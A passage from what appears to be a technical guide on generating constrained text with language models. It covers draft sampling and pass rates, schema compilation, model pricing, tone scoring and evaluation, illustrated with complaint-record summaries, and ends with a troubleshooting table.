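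Latency depends on whether the program generates drafts one after another or in parallel. At a pass rate of 20%, about one run in twenty needs 14 or more drafts to get one that passes. Generating 14 in parallel avoids the wait, but every run then produces all 14, even when fewer would have been enough.

Each new schema also adds a delay because the provider has to compile it. Anthropic keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use and abandons any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar, so making fields required keeps the grammar smaller.

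Price differences between models can outweigh all of this. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. One Fable draft therefore costs as much as 80 Luna drafts of the same length. Generating many Luna drafts is worthwhile if each has some chance of passing, whatever the input, but it won't help with hard inputs on which Luna always fails.

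### The complaint records

For the complaint records, a schema mode is enough. The procedure has four steps:

1. Enforce the schema with the provider's mask, and allow the category and date to be null. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema.
2. Ask in the prompt for a formal summary of about 50 words, the middle of the permitted range.
3. Count the words and reject any record outside 40 to 60.
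4. Once three records have passed, score their tone and keep the most formal.

Suppose the pilot shows that 70% of drafts have the right length and that 80% are formal, whatever their length. The joint pass rate is 56%, so a program with perfect checkers would need 1.8 drafts on average to find one that passes. If the prompt had left out length and tone and the rates had been 15% and 30%, it would have needed 22. In this example, adding a few tokens of instructions to the prompt avoids about 20 drafts.

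No tone scorer is perfect. Suppose the scorer approves 90% of formal summaries and 10% of informal ones, and the program picks at random from the approved summaries, or from all the summaries if the scorer approves none. The table shows what happens as the program collects more records of the right length before choosing.

| Records of the right length | Drafts needed on average | Chosen summary is formal |
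|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 93% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 14.3 | 97% |

Going from three records to ten more than triples the number of drafts but gains only about one point, because the scorer's errors limit further improvement. If the scorer only approves or rejects, it is better to stop at the first record that passes both checks. This takes 1.9 drafts on average, and 97% of the results are formal. Reranking three records is worthwhile if the scorer can measure differences in quality between acceptable records, or if the drafts run in parallel. Seven parallel drafts give a 97% chance of at least three with the right length.

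These figures assume that every complaint is equally easy to summarise. Suppose drafts have the right length 85% of the time for four complaints in five, and 10% of the time for the rest, which are long and involved. The average is still 70%, but collecting three records now takes an average of 8.8 drafts instead of 4.3. A limit on retries prevents most of this waste. If the first four drafts all miss the range, there is a 99.7% chance that the complaint is one of the hard ones, and the program should change its approach. It could give the model the actual word count and ask for a revision, or summarise the complaint in two stages.

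If each draft uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including reasoning, 4.3 drafts cost about 12 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.15 cents with GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic halves the price for batches that can wait. A small model may be enough for the tone scores. OpenAI's Decisions interface, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, answers up to 400 fixed-format questions per request, and OpenAI says it is ten times faster than the main interface. The team should first compare the Decisions interface's answers with people's ratings of a sample of summaries.

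### Judging the result

The final test needs inputs that were not in the pilot, since the team will have adjusted the prompt to suit the pilot inputs. The main figure is the joint pass rate of the whole system's output, counting refusals, timeouts and inputs that used up all their retries as failures. The rule for zero passes also applies to zero failures, so 300 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%.

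To compare two methods, a team can run both on the same inputs and count the cases where only one succeeds. Suppose method A succeeds on 12 of 200 complaints where B fails, and B succeeds on 4 where A fails. A's success rate is four percentage points higher, but a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the methods were equally good. The team should also give both methods the same budget, or the comparison may only show that more drafts help.

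Quality needs its own score, because a text can pass every constraint and still be bad. The fairest comparison uses only inputs on which both methods passed. Otherwise a method that succeeds on difficult inputs looks worse because its score includes them. Ordinary drafts that happened to pass in the pilot are a useful reference, because they are samples from the target distribution. If masked or guided texts read worse than these drafts, the control is probably lowering quality.

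Diversity matters when generating test data or stories, but not when writing a single record of a complaint. The simplest way to measure it is to produce 20 outputs for one input, count how many word sequences they share, and compare the result with the same count for ordinary drafts that passed the constraint check.

The judge of tone or quality must be separate from the scorer that selected the drafts. Suppose only 20% of summaries were formal, and the program used the same scorer as before to choose each one from ten drafts. The scorer would approve 95% of the chosen summaries, but only 66% would really be formal. A different model makes a better judge, but two models can make the same mistakes, so people should also rate a sample without knowing which method produced each text.

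### Recognising failures

The table lists common symptoms, with the likeliest cause and a first remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every retry on an input breaks the same rule | The pass probability for that input is close to zero | Reword the prompt, relax the rule or change models |
| Most constraints pass individually but few texts pass them all | Too many constraints in one request | Split the task, or give some constraints to code |
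| The text becomes repetitive or fixates on one subject | Guidance is too strong | Lower the strength until quality recovers |
| Changing the strength has no visible effect | The setting never reached the model | Try an extreme value that should ruin the text |
| The scorer's ratings rise with more drafts but the separate judge's don't | The program is selecting the scorer's mistakes | Use fewer drafts or a better scorer |
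| The output is valid but has strange names, placeholders or cut-off sentences | The mask blocked what the model was about to write | Run without the mask and see which good outputs the checker rejects |
| The output stops partway through, or is empty | Reasoning used up the token limit | Raise the limit or lower the reasoning effort |
| Parallel drafts all share an opening | Resampling copied one draft too early | Resample less often or start with more drafts |
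| Each revision fixes one rule and breaks another | The constraints pull against each other | Recheck everything after each revision, and stop after a few rounds |

Some of these symptoms can have more than one cause. An odd category in a complaint record, for example, might come from the mask, the prompt or the complaint itself. Turning off one component at a time and rerunning the same inputs usually identifies the cause, as long as the team has saved both the rejected and the accepted drafts.
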